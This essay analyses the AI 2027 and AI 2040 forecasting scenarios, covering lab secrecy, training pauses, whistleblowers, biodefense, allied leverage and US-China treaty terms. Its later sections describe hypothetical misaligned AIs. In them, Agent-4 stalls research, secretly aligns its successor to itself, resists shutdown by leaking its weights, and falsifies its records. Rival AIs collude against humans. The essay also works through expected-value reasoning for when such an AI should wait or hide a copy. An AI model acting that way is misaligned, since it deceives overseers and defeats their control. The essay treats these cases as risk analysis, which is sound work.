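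Stock market listings could make secrecy harder to sustain. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic began trading on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that private demonstrations would keep investors paying during the intelligence explosion. But American securities rules bar a listed company from giving important news only to selected investors, unless they agree to keep it confidential, in which case they may not trade on it. A listed OpenBrain could still withhold its model, but it would have to reassure most of its shareholders without showing them what it had built.

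### Rivals who wait until July

The trailing labs in *AI 2027* seem to have a better option than lobbying. If the five largest had pooled their compute in the spring, instead of giving it to OpenBrain in the autumn, they would have had 30 percent of the world total, 1.5 times OpenBrain's share. A lab that thought second place meant ruin should have been willing to share power with four others.

But OpenBrain's secrecy would have kept the trailing labs from seeing how urgent this was, at least until rumors reached them. They would also have faced antitrust law. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) notes that even coordination to slow AI down can be legally difficult and may need government support. That support would have been much harder to get for a joint effort to overtake the President's favorite company. The trailing labs' failure to merge is therefore easier to believe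 than their failure to ask for rules earlier.

Real companies have asked for limits much earlier than the trailing labs do in the story. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Amodei's September essay called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. The essay and their responses came ten months before the trailing labs begin lobbying in the story.

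In *AI 2027*, the laggards want regulation and the leader resists it, but this proposal came from Amodei, whose company was ahead. Karpf, who thinks companies shouldn't police themselves, pointed out that Anthropic was winning and preparing its stock offering when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader can gain from rules that hold everyone to the same pace, because they protect its position. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain a reason to oppose limits on itself but leaves out the possibility that the company might want limits on everyone.

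### Employees who speak up

Of OpenBrain's roughly 3,000 employees, only 200 know what Agent-2 can do. Ten of them work on alignment, which means giving AI the right goals, and another 15 work on related safety teams. After the company sidelines or fires its safety sympathizers in May, very few people remain who both know about Agent-2's abilities and worry about them, so it is believable that only one leak occurs.

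In 2026 many more people spoke up, and they did so earlier. On 28 July the blogger Reece (2026) linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs argued that industry, government and society might need the option to gain time to deal with emerging risks. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a public statement in which OpenAI agreed that AI development might someday accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Siddiqui also mentions resignations and viral warnings from former researchers.

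OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October more closely resembled the story. The company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), all three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

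If the researchers are right, a real company has already done something like what OpenBrain does in May 2027, though OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaching confidentiality, which most companies would punish. Either way, the dismissals didn't keep the dispute quiet, because the three published a letter and talked to reporters. They also said they feared the company's messages about the case had discouraged the remaining staff from disagreeing openly. OpenBrain might likewise end up with staff less willing to speak up and several well-informed public critics, months before the memo leaks.

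Employees can also threaten to leave together. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. In *AI 2027*, employee protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's CEO. Nobody threatens to walk out over Agent-4, and the threat might not work by then, because AI does so much of the research that losing staff in May is "only somewhat costly" to the company. Employees lose bargaining power as the intelligence explosion proceeds, so those who want to use it would do better to act early, as the signers of the July letter did.

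Outside evaluators could also alert a company to trouble. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR roughly the access an employee has. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with some by November. Their role includes reporting incidents, so an evaluator at OpenBrain might have raised the alarm in the story's September without risking a career. But OpenBrain would have had to let the evaluator into its group of 200, and in the story it avoids showing its models to Britain's AI Security Institute by counting only external releases as deployment.

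OpenBrain's leaders could keep the evidence against Agent-4 to themselves, because it consists of odd test results inside the company. Companies did disclose serious misbehavior by their models in 2026, which might suggest that OpenBrain would admit its problem too. In July, for example, an OpenAI safety test turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But Hugging Face could have reported that attack even if OpenAI had not.

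### Giving up the chips

Based on the story's numbers, the compute that the five trailing labs give up for "token payments" is worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. DeepCent's main site has the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which is 60 percent of China's compute, and China has 10 percent of the world's. The world therefore has the equivalent of about 83 million H100s, and the trailing labs' 30 percent share is 25 million. OpenBrain paid about $100 billion for its first 2.5 million, including the datacenters, or $40,000 each. At that price, the trailing labs' compute would cost $1 trillion. Even if prices had fallen by three quarters, it would be worth $250 billion.

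A chief executive who sold $50 billion of equipment for a token payment, and got a seat on the Oversight Committee in return, would have an obvious conflict of interest, and shareholders would sue. At Meta and Alphabet the founders hold most of the votes, so they could approve such a deal more easily, but other shareholders could still sue. Although much less than the company's survival was at stake, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon reached a judge within weeks.

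Speed would help OpenBrain more than the law would. A judge could block the transfer at the start. Otherwise, a court could award damages in 2029, but by then superintelligence would have made the money less important. The executives might also decide that a share of control over superintelligence is worth more than a company about to become obsolete. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, the executives have another reason to join, because they distrust OpenBrain's safety record and would gain some say over safety there.

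They would consent only if they believed that the leader would soon control everything. They apparently didn't believe this in the spring, or they would have done more than wait until July to lobby. The leak of the Agent-4 memo in October could have changed their minds, but the story is then plausible only if all five did so within about a month and none held out for better terms.

Aschenbrenner's merger avoids the problem of paying the companies' owners, since he expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. With that much money, the government could offer them close to what their companies are worth, and its contracts could leave them as shareholders in a joint venture. The harder problem is that the labs' founders don't trust each other. Several of today's labs exist because their founders didn't want someone else to control AGI. In an old email that came out in Musk's lawsuit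 against Altman, OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever wrote that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and warned against giving Musk a position that would let him become a dictator himself.

*AI 2027* deals with this distrust better than *Situational Awareness*. Every member of the enlarged Oversight Committee can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI. Rivals might accept a merger on those terms even if they would never agree to work for one another. In 2026, though, the same people discussed coordinated pauses and common rules, which would let each of them keep his company.

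### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was "very substantial" in such a close race.

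Less than five months before the delay, the AI Futures Project did not expect the winner of the race to slow down alone. Anthropic was arguably ahead and acted without waiting for an agreement, so the delay, taken literally, is a counterexample.

It is a small one, however. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, modeled its effects the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay. Three days is about 3 percent of a three-month lead. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose six weeks of pretraining without losing six weeks of progress.

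The 14-day waiting period would matter more. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. OpenBrain makes a far larger sacrifice in the slowdown ending, one that no real company has matched. It replaces Agent-4, which could speed up research 70-fold, with a safer model that speeds it up 20-fold, and loses its entire lead.

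Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. Under the LessWrong post, a commenter called Archimedes wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone would blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead. People had raised similar doubts about OpenAI in August, when it paused some reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Yicai reported suspicions that labs might start to cite safety whenever a training run went badly.

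OpenAI had more to lose by pausing than Anthropic did. Its quarterly operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. It still stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that. It also adopted a monitoring system that used about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitored. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, by Heath (2026), links the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

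Neither company acted entirely alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning about two weeks after OpenAI did. Lotz adds that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September. Each may have found it easier to stop because the other had, or both may have been reacting to the same run of accidents. Only Anthropic's November delay came without an incident, and by then each company had seen the other pause without being ruined.

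A company can rationally slow down a little and still refuse to stop. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, suggested that Anthropic might see an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. If it also has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 percent. If Anthropic quits, that falls to 60 percent. Now suppose a delay would raise the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first from 80 to 90 percent, but lower its chance of being first to w. The overall chance becomes 0.9w + 0.6(1 − w), which is above 70 percent as long as w is more than a third. On these numbers, Anthropic should accept a delay even if it makes the company considerably less likely to be first, but not if it puts the company out of the race.

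OpenAI's leaders could do the same calculation with the names reversed. If every lab thinks it is the safest, each will pause briefly but none will quit. The AI Futures Project suspects that the heads of the leading labs reason much like this, each seeing himself as the lesser evil. Amodei hopes to lead a "race to the top" on safety, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

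Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. OpenBrain's leaders could sincerely make the same promise in September 2027 and keep using Agent-4, because they have only circumstantial evidence against it. In the slowdown ending, researchers find proof only after the company has begun to slow down.

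## Whether allies, defenders and rival AIs would stand still

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, more than two and a half years pass between the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4 and the death of nearly everyone. During that time AI cures most diseases and fills new economic zones with robot factories. In mid-2030 Consensus-1, the joint successor of the American and Chinese systems, releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities. It then triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors. Governments have done almost nothing to protect their people from such an attack, and no AI has warned them.

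### Buterin's case for defense

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. He points out that its infographic shows cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

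His biological case starts with measures that already exist or are under development. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid tests for infection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the three measures would cut that number to about one or less. Constant genetic sequencing of the environment would also make it hard for a new germ to spread unnoticed.

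The factor of 18 assumes that nearly everyone has these protections. If they covered only half of all transmission, a germ that would otherwise infect 18 people per case would still infect 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 1 = 9.5. Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would be safe. That fits the AIs in the story, which care more about reliability than speed. But a cautious AI might simply wait, since its robots multiply faster than anyone's defenses.

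Buterin admits he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most experts. He expects defense to win eventually because developers with a superhuman bug finder can run it before they release a program, leaving attackers little to find. But if an attacker had such a tool before developers did, they would find many bugs, so defenders need it early. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave some defenders a head start. In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the Pentagon, which values it as a weapon.

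Buterin would counter manipulation with AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them, starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make important decisions. This may be the weakest of his three cases, because the manipulation in the story is ordinary. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that Agent-5 mostly lobbies and gives advice, and that the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. Software that spots scams wouldn't protect an official from an adviser whose advice is nearly always good.

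### Who would build the defenses

Buterin lists three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack their defenses, and it must not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that the race ending fails these conditions. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, so OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs develop nearly all the new technology. No friendly second-strongest AI exists to install the filters, and nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to its user until it is too late.

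He conceded that events would probably be messier than a single night of bioweapons and could look more like a war, but he thinks humans would lose that war too. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

The two leading AIs would also have to hold back effective defenses without arousing suspicion. Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented under Kokotajlo's post, thought OpenBrain's employees could catch this by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for another 50, and treating any excellent idea missing from the AI's list as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo answered that experts could already list reforms that would stop OpenAI from amassing too much power, but few people would conclude the company was evil for not adopting them. OpenBrain's AIs could fund plenty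 of impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop them.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that a company with trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind a rival. Davidson thinks six months matters little, because both a takeover and a defense against one need years of physical construction. In the story, the economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, enough for either purpose. Labor would not be a constraint on installing filters in every large building by mid-2030, but Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart direct the robots.

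Humans would have had to start building defenses against bioweapons earlier, and in the story they have a reason to. In July 2027, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini can guide amateurs through making a bioweapon. The government believes that terrorists who obtained its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. Officials who believe that should want air filters, germicidal lamps and pathogen sensors immediately, whether or not they trust OpenBrain's AI. The White House could see that this is a better option and begin, since the simplest measures don't require superintelligence and Agent-4 doesn't exist yet to interfere.

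Real governments might still not take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, noted under Kokotajlo's post that even Covid didn't end laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone lead to massive investment in defenses. Kokotajlo and Buterin agree that slower progress would leave more room for defense. At the pace of *AI 2027*, Buterin's objection makes the sudden extinction less plausible, but not the loss of control that comes before it.

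### Allies with something to withhold

America's allies know very little for most of 2027. In August the White House gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3 to gain goodwill in case of a conflict. After the October leak, furious European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause, but nobody there threatens to withhold anything.

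Several countries could disrupt America's supply of AI chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones, Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the process, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. A memory embargo could delay new chips within months. A refusal to sell new printing machines would take a year or more to affect production, but losing ASML's engineers and spare parts would affect factories sooner.

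Even the fastest of these embargoes would come too late if it began at the October summits, because OpenBrain would keep the chips it already had. But the allies could have started bargaining in July, when OpenBrain announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini. They would also still have some leverage after the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the robot economy depends heavily on supplies from the human economy at first, so an embargo in early 2028 could slow factory construction even if it barely slowed research.

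These countries have good reasons not to impose an embargo. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter an invasion, and Japan and South Korea host American troops. ASML gets the light sources for its best machines from a subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by blocking their export. The Dutch government has so far refused to let ASML sell those machines to China, as Washington wanted. These allies would be more likely to ask Washington for concessions than to cut off supplies.

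*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, does give US allies something. Agent-4 survives an attempt to shut it down and offers its services to other governments. To compete, the US sets aside 15 percent of its AI compute for countries that allow inspections of their datacenters. It also gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee, including on any decision that could bring America a decisive strategic advantage. The scenario names these allies as the Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea, Germany, France and Israel, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, which could do the most damage to the chip supply.

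*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, by the research group Forethought, advises countries that can't catch up to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which become more valuable as AI improves. It recommends that those with nuclear weapons keep the ability to retaliate after an attack. It also advises all of these countries to press for American military AI that obeys international law, because a superintelligence that refused to crush them would protect them however far behind they fell. Such a legal constraint wouldn't protect them in the race ending, since Agent-5 ignores the rules OpenBrain wrote for it.

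### A coalition against the superpowers

Countries that can neither win the race nor stop it alone may side with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The description fits the allies in *AI 2027* fairly well. The wager also depends on the superpower keeping control of its AI, which its allies can do nothing to ensure.

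The researchers propose a treaty that the middle powers could start without the US or China. Members would stop selling AI chips and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a superpower crossed agreed limits in its AI research, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then sanctions and embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to self-defense, as if the research were an armed attack. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.

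The population threshold is much harder for America's rich allies to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of world GDP but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries to join them, and those governments may care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

Washington could also use trade deals to persuade members to leave the coalition one by one. Canada, for example, sends about three quarters of its exports to the US. Suppose ten countries together have a 30 percent chance of preventing a superintelligence that would leave each of them worse off by 100, and each departure lowers that chance by 3 percentage points. A country that leaves loses 3 in expectation, so an American trade deal worth 5 would tempt it. If all ten accept such deals, each loses 30 in expectation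 and gains 5. A penalty of more than 2 for leaving would deter members from accepting a deal worth 5, but Washington could offer more, and each departure would leave fewer countries to enforce the penalty.

Timing is also a problem. An earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, says that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. It also accepts that a superpower close to total victory might put up with even complete economic isolation. The treaty would therefore have to exist well before the story's October summits.

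So far, middle powers have preferred agreements that threaten no one. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the US nor China signed. Three weeks later the UK Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 works by consensus and includes the US and China, so either could block terms it disliked.

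These efforts make the story's summits look realistic. A leaked memo about an AI working against its makers might push governments further, but they would have to work out what to threaten in the same weeks they needed to carry out those threats.

### Why Agent-4 builds its replacement

In October 2027 Agent-4 is the most capable AI in the world, and its main task is to design its replacement. OpenBrain's managers have to worry that Agent-4 doesn't share their goals, and Agent-4 faces the same problem with Agent-5.

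In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, which happens routinely in their work. But the collective wants to survive and gain influence, and it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The collective has the resources to get this right, since its 300,000 copies think at 60 times human speed and each does five years of thinking in a month. It can also put copies of itself inside the new system, which human researchers can't easily do with their own minds.

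The blogger Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, still doubts that a month is enough. He gives Agent-4 a 7.4 percent chance of solving the problem in that time and a 21.3 percent chance of believing that it has, though he says these figures come from intuition. He expects an unconvinced Agent-4 to stall. It might write code only slightly better than Agent-3's, or let a flaw into Agent-5 and then raise the alarm about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues, in an appendix, also have Agent-4 hold back research that would lead to its own replacement, so the disagreement is mostly about how long it would stall.

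Suppose a successor built now has a probability a of serving Agent-4, and more research would raise this to b. Suppose also that during the delay there is a probability d that humans catch Agent-4 or a rival overtakes it. Agent-4 should wait if

b(1 − d) > a.

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, Agent-4 should wait only if d is less than a third. By October d could well be higher, with four of ten committee members already voting to slow down and DeepCent two months behind. But if a is only 0.074, as Gatlen thinks, Agent-4 should wait unless d is above about 92 percent. A three-month stall would put DeepCent ahead, and the committee would lose its main reason to keep using Agent-4.

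### Why Agent-4 gives up

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 does not fight back even when it faces shutdown. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets half a million copies share thoughts, researchers question older copies separately until their lies contradict each other, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Yet Agent-4 has been running OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could probably take control of some of the servers it runs on.

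AI 2027 keeps Agent-4 in the datacenter because humans would eventually notice an escape, whereas an AI that looks trustworthy gets to design its successor. That reasoning makes sense in September but much less in October, when a newspaper has published the accusations against it and the oversight committee is almost evenly divided. An AI facing roughly even odds of being shut down should at least hide a copy of itself.

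Kokotajlo now agrees, and in comments published with the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario he calls it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He says it would probably find some way to resist. In the new scenario, it makes plans before anyone accuses it. Escaping alone would leave it with few chips, no powerful allies and no excuse if humans caught it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. After the US and China both stop running it, it publishes its weights online and tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the US shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, cautiously start using it.

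The change makes the outcome much worse for humans. In *AI 2027*, the slowdown leaves the American government and its AI with most of the resources in space. In the new scenario, Agent-4 and its Chinese partner bargain for three quarters of them.

### The bargain between the AIs

DeepCent-2, China's best AI in early 2028, recognizes that Agent-5 is deceiving the Americans, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals but agree to help each other against humans. The American and Chinese governments believe they are replacing both systems with a neutral peacekeeper, Consensus-1, but it serves the two AIs.

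In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the two AIs enforce their bargain without having to trust each other. They gradually replace the chips on both sides with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side breaks the deal when 30 percent of its chips are new, it has to fight that 30 percent as well as all of its rival's forces.

DeepCent-2 does need to know what goals Consensus-1 will have, though. Gatlen doubts that it could check whether a much smarter Agent-5 was cheating in the design, or that anyone could extract the values of two AIs and merge them in time. He suggests a lottery as a simpler deal. Suppose a fight would give Agent-5 a 40 percent chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 10 percent chance, and would otherwise destroy both. They could instead agree to delete one of them at random, with an 80 percent chance that Agent-5 survives, which would double each AI's chance of survival.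 But no one stronger than both AIs exists to make the loser accept the result.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, argued that humans can't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because it would secretly sabotage any tool it gave them for checking its promises. The same argument applies to an AI that is much weaker than its partner. Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses by mid-2028, while DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman at the start of that year. The bargain works only if DeepCent-2 is close enough to Agent-5 in ability to inspect their joint design, even though humans are too far behind to inspect either AI. That is possible, but the race ending doesn't establish it.

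DeepCent-2 could instead expose Agent-5 and ask humans for a reward. GideonF, another commenter, suggested that a misaligned AI might prefer getting 80 percent of the universe from humans to splitting it equally with two other AIs. If the three AIs have a 90 percent chance of taking over, each expects 0.9 × 1/3 = 30 percent of the universe. An offer of 80 percent is then better if the AI thinks humans are more than 37.5 percent likely to keep their promise, while an offer of 10 percent is worse even if humans are certain to keep it.

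Lukas Finnveden, a researcher in the same discussion, thought humans probably wouldn't offer an AI enough, even to save themselves. Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that an AI might be nearly as happy with a small share as a large one. He also thought humans had an advantage in making promises, because they have courts and laws they intend to keep, whereas an AI plotting a coup is already lying and breaking the law. Finnveden answered that a few individuals couldn't give an AI lasting legal rights or any means of punishing humans who broke their word.

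In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, AIs bargain with humans. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner give themselves only a 10 percent chance of taking over, so they offer to leave Earth alone. They make the offer to Elara-3, a rival American company's AI that is loyal to humans and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The conspirators in the race ending of *AI 2027* lack both of these reasons to negotiate, because they are likely to win and humans have no AI they can trust.

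More competing labs would help only if at least one built an AI that was loyal to people. If five labs each had an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If they all used the same methods and succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 20 percent. The researcher Abram Demski raised this problem in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, noting that even thousands of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, which is roughly where they are now. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

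An honest rival would also have to convince people. In the 2026 scenario, the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. They run hundreds of tests over a week, and Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against humans. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The human experts can't tell for certain which AI is lying and conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The President shuts it down on that evidence.

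## Whether the US-China deals in the scenarios would hold

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the President turns down China's offer of a pause because America is winning. America is also winning in *AI 2040*, but the President proposes a deal in 2029. China accepts, and superintelligence arrives eleven years later.

Mostly the same people wrote both scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that the writers decided America would make only good choices in the new scenario. Everyone else has to behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. The plan therefore depends on whether China would accept the offer and whether two governments that distrust each other would keep the deal through the American elections of 2032 and 2036.

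### What each side would gain by signing

Kokotajlo thinks the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. He told 80,000 Hours that America is probably less likely than China to want one, because it is ahead and will be tempted to keep going. But he doesn't think China wants one now either. Its leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI, and they believe time is on their side. He expects them to reconsider if they see that America's advantage in compute will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives.

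*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on LessWrong, argues that the US-China deals probably wouldn't hold. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. It argues that a rising and confident country is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it may not see coming. Kokotajlo conceded in the comments that his case that China would sign would be much weaker if China caught up, or if its leaders didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that America would then have more reason to sign.

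He gives three reasons why a country in the lead might want a deal. It could lose control of its own AI. Whoever commanded that AI, whether a chief executive or a president, could end American democracy. And frightened rivals could start a world war. He thinks even a power-hungry executive might prefer a deal to a struggle over who becomes dictator, since most contenders would lose.

Friedman objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who gets what. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Under the plan, America would concede much of its lead in compute. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, the plan has America's share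 of the world's compute falling from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 percent to 20 percent.

Whether any terms could satisfy both sides depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose the winner gets everything, worth 100, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. America thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning. China, which expects its position to improve with time, puts its own chance at 50 percent. If both think the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 to America and 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 to China. Those add up to 117, so no division of 100 can give both sides more than they expect from racing. If both think the risk is 40 percent, racing is worth only 48 and 30, so a deal could give each side that much and still have 22 left to divide.

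The deal carries risks of its own. If America puts its chance of winning at a, China puts its own at c, the race has a probability r of catastrophe and the deal has a probability d, then acceptable terms exist only if

(a + c)(1 − r) < 1 − d.

Kokotajlo puts d at roughly 15 percent. With a + c at 1.3, as in the example, a bargain is available only if r is above about 35 percent. He believes humans would more likely than not lose control in a race, so his own estimates meet that condition. An official who puts that risk at 10 percent should side with Friedman.

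In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to two readers with a similar objection. They think China might accept equality but never a deal that keeps America ahead, while America will insist on staying ahead. He admits that there may be no terms both could accept. But he thinks that countries often manage to trade when they have a lot to gain, and that peace treaties often include concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing. This is persuasive only if the leaders want to be safe and rich, because two governments that each care only about being ahead of the other cannot both gain from a deal.

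Kokotajlo's favorite precedent is the alliance between the US and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, which nobody expected until Hitler invaded Russia. The allies planned the war together while Soviet spies were stealing the secrets of the atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union had already been attacked, and the danger was clear without experts to explain it. Similarly, in many of the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, though not most, the American and Chinese players agree to unplug their datacenters, usually after an AI has gone rogue and it is too late.

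Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, with an offer to China coming later. Richard Ngo, a researcher who gave feedback on drafts, argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China does. One rule Kokotajlo suggests would make companies spend 80 percent of their compute on customers and 20 percent on research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent, and that China would slow down too because it learns so much from American labs. By October the AI Futures Project had published tentative proposals for domestic rules, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026). Starting at home avoids the problem of agreeing on terms with China, but it could make a later deal harder. Kokotajlo expects China to sign because it fears being left behind, and it would have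 less reason to fear that if America slowed down.

### Counting and watching the chips

Plan A begins with each government declaring where its AI chips are and letting the other inspect the sites. Kokotajlo estimates that big companies' large datacenters hold about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI progress. Alexander estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, partly by following the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

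Smuggling could make the chip count inaccurate even if both governments were honest. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where American chips smuggled into China end up. It would then be unable to prove that it had no secret project, and Washington would assume that it had one. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

Once the count is complete, the two countries move their chips to licensed sites, and each sends inspectors to the other's sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors could start checking where the chips are immediately if governments let them in, but checking remotely requires special features on the chips. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Alexander says the devices needed for this are one to two years from being ready. According to the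 80,000 Hours summary, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and each new datacenter would cost an extra 0.1 to 1 percent.

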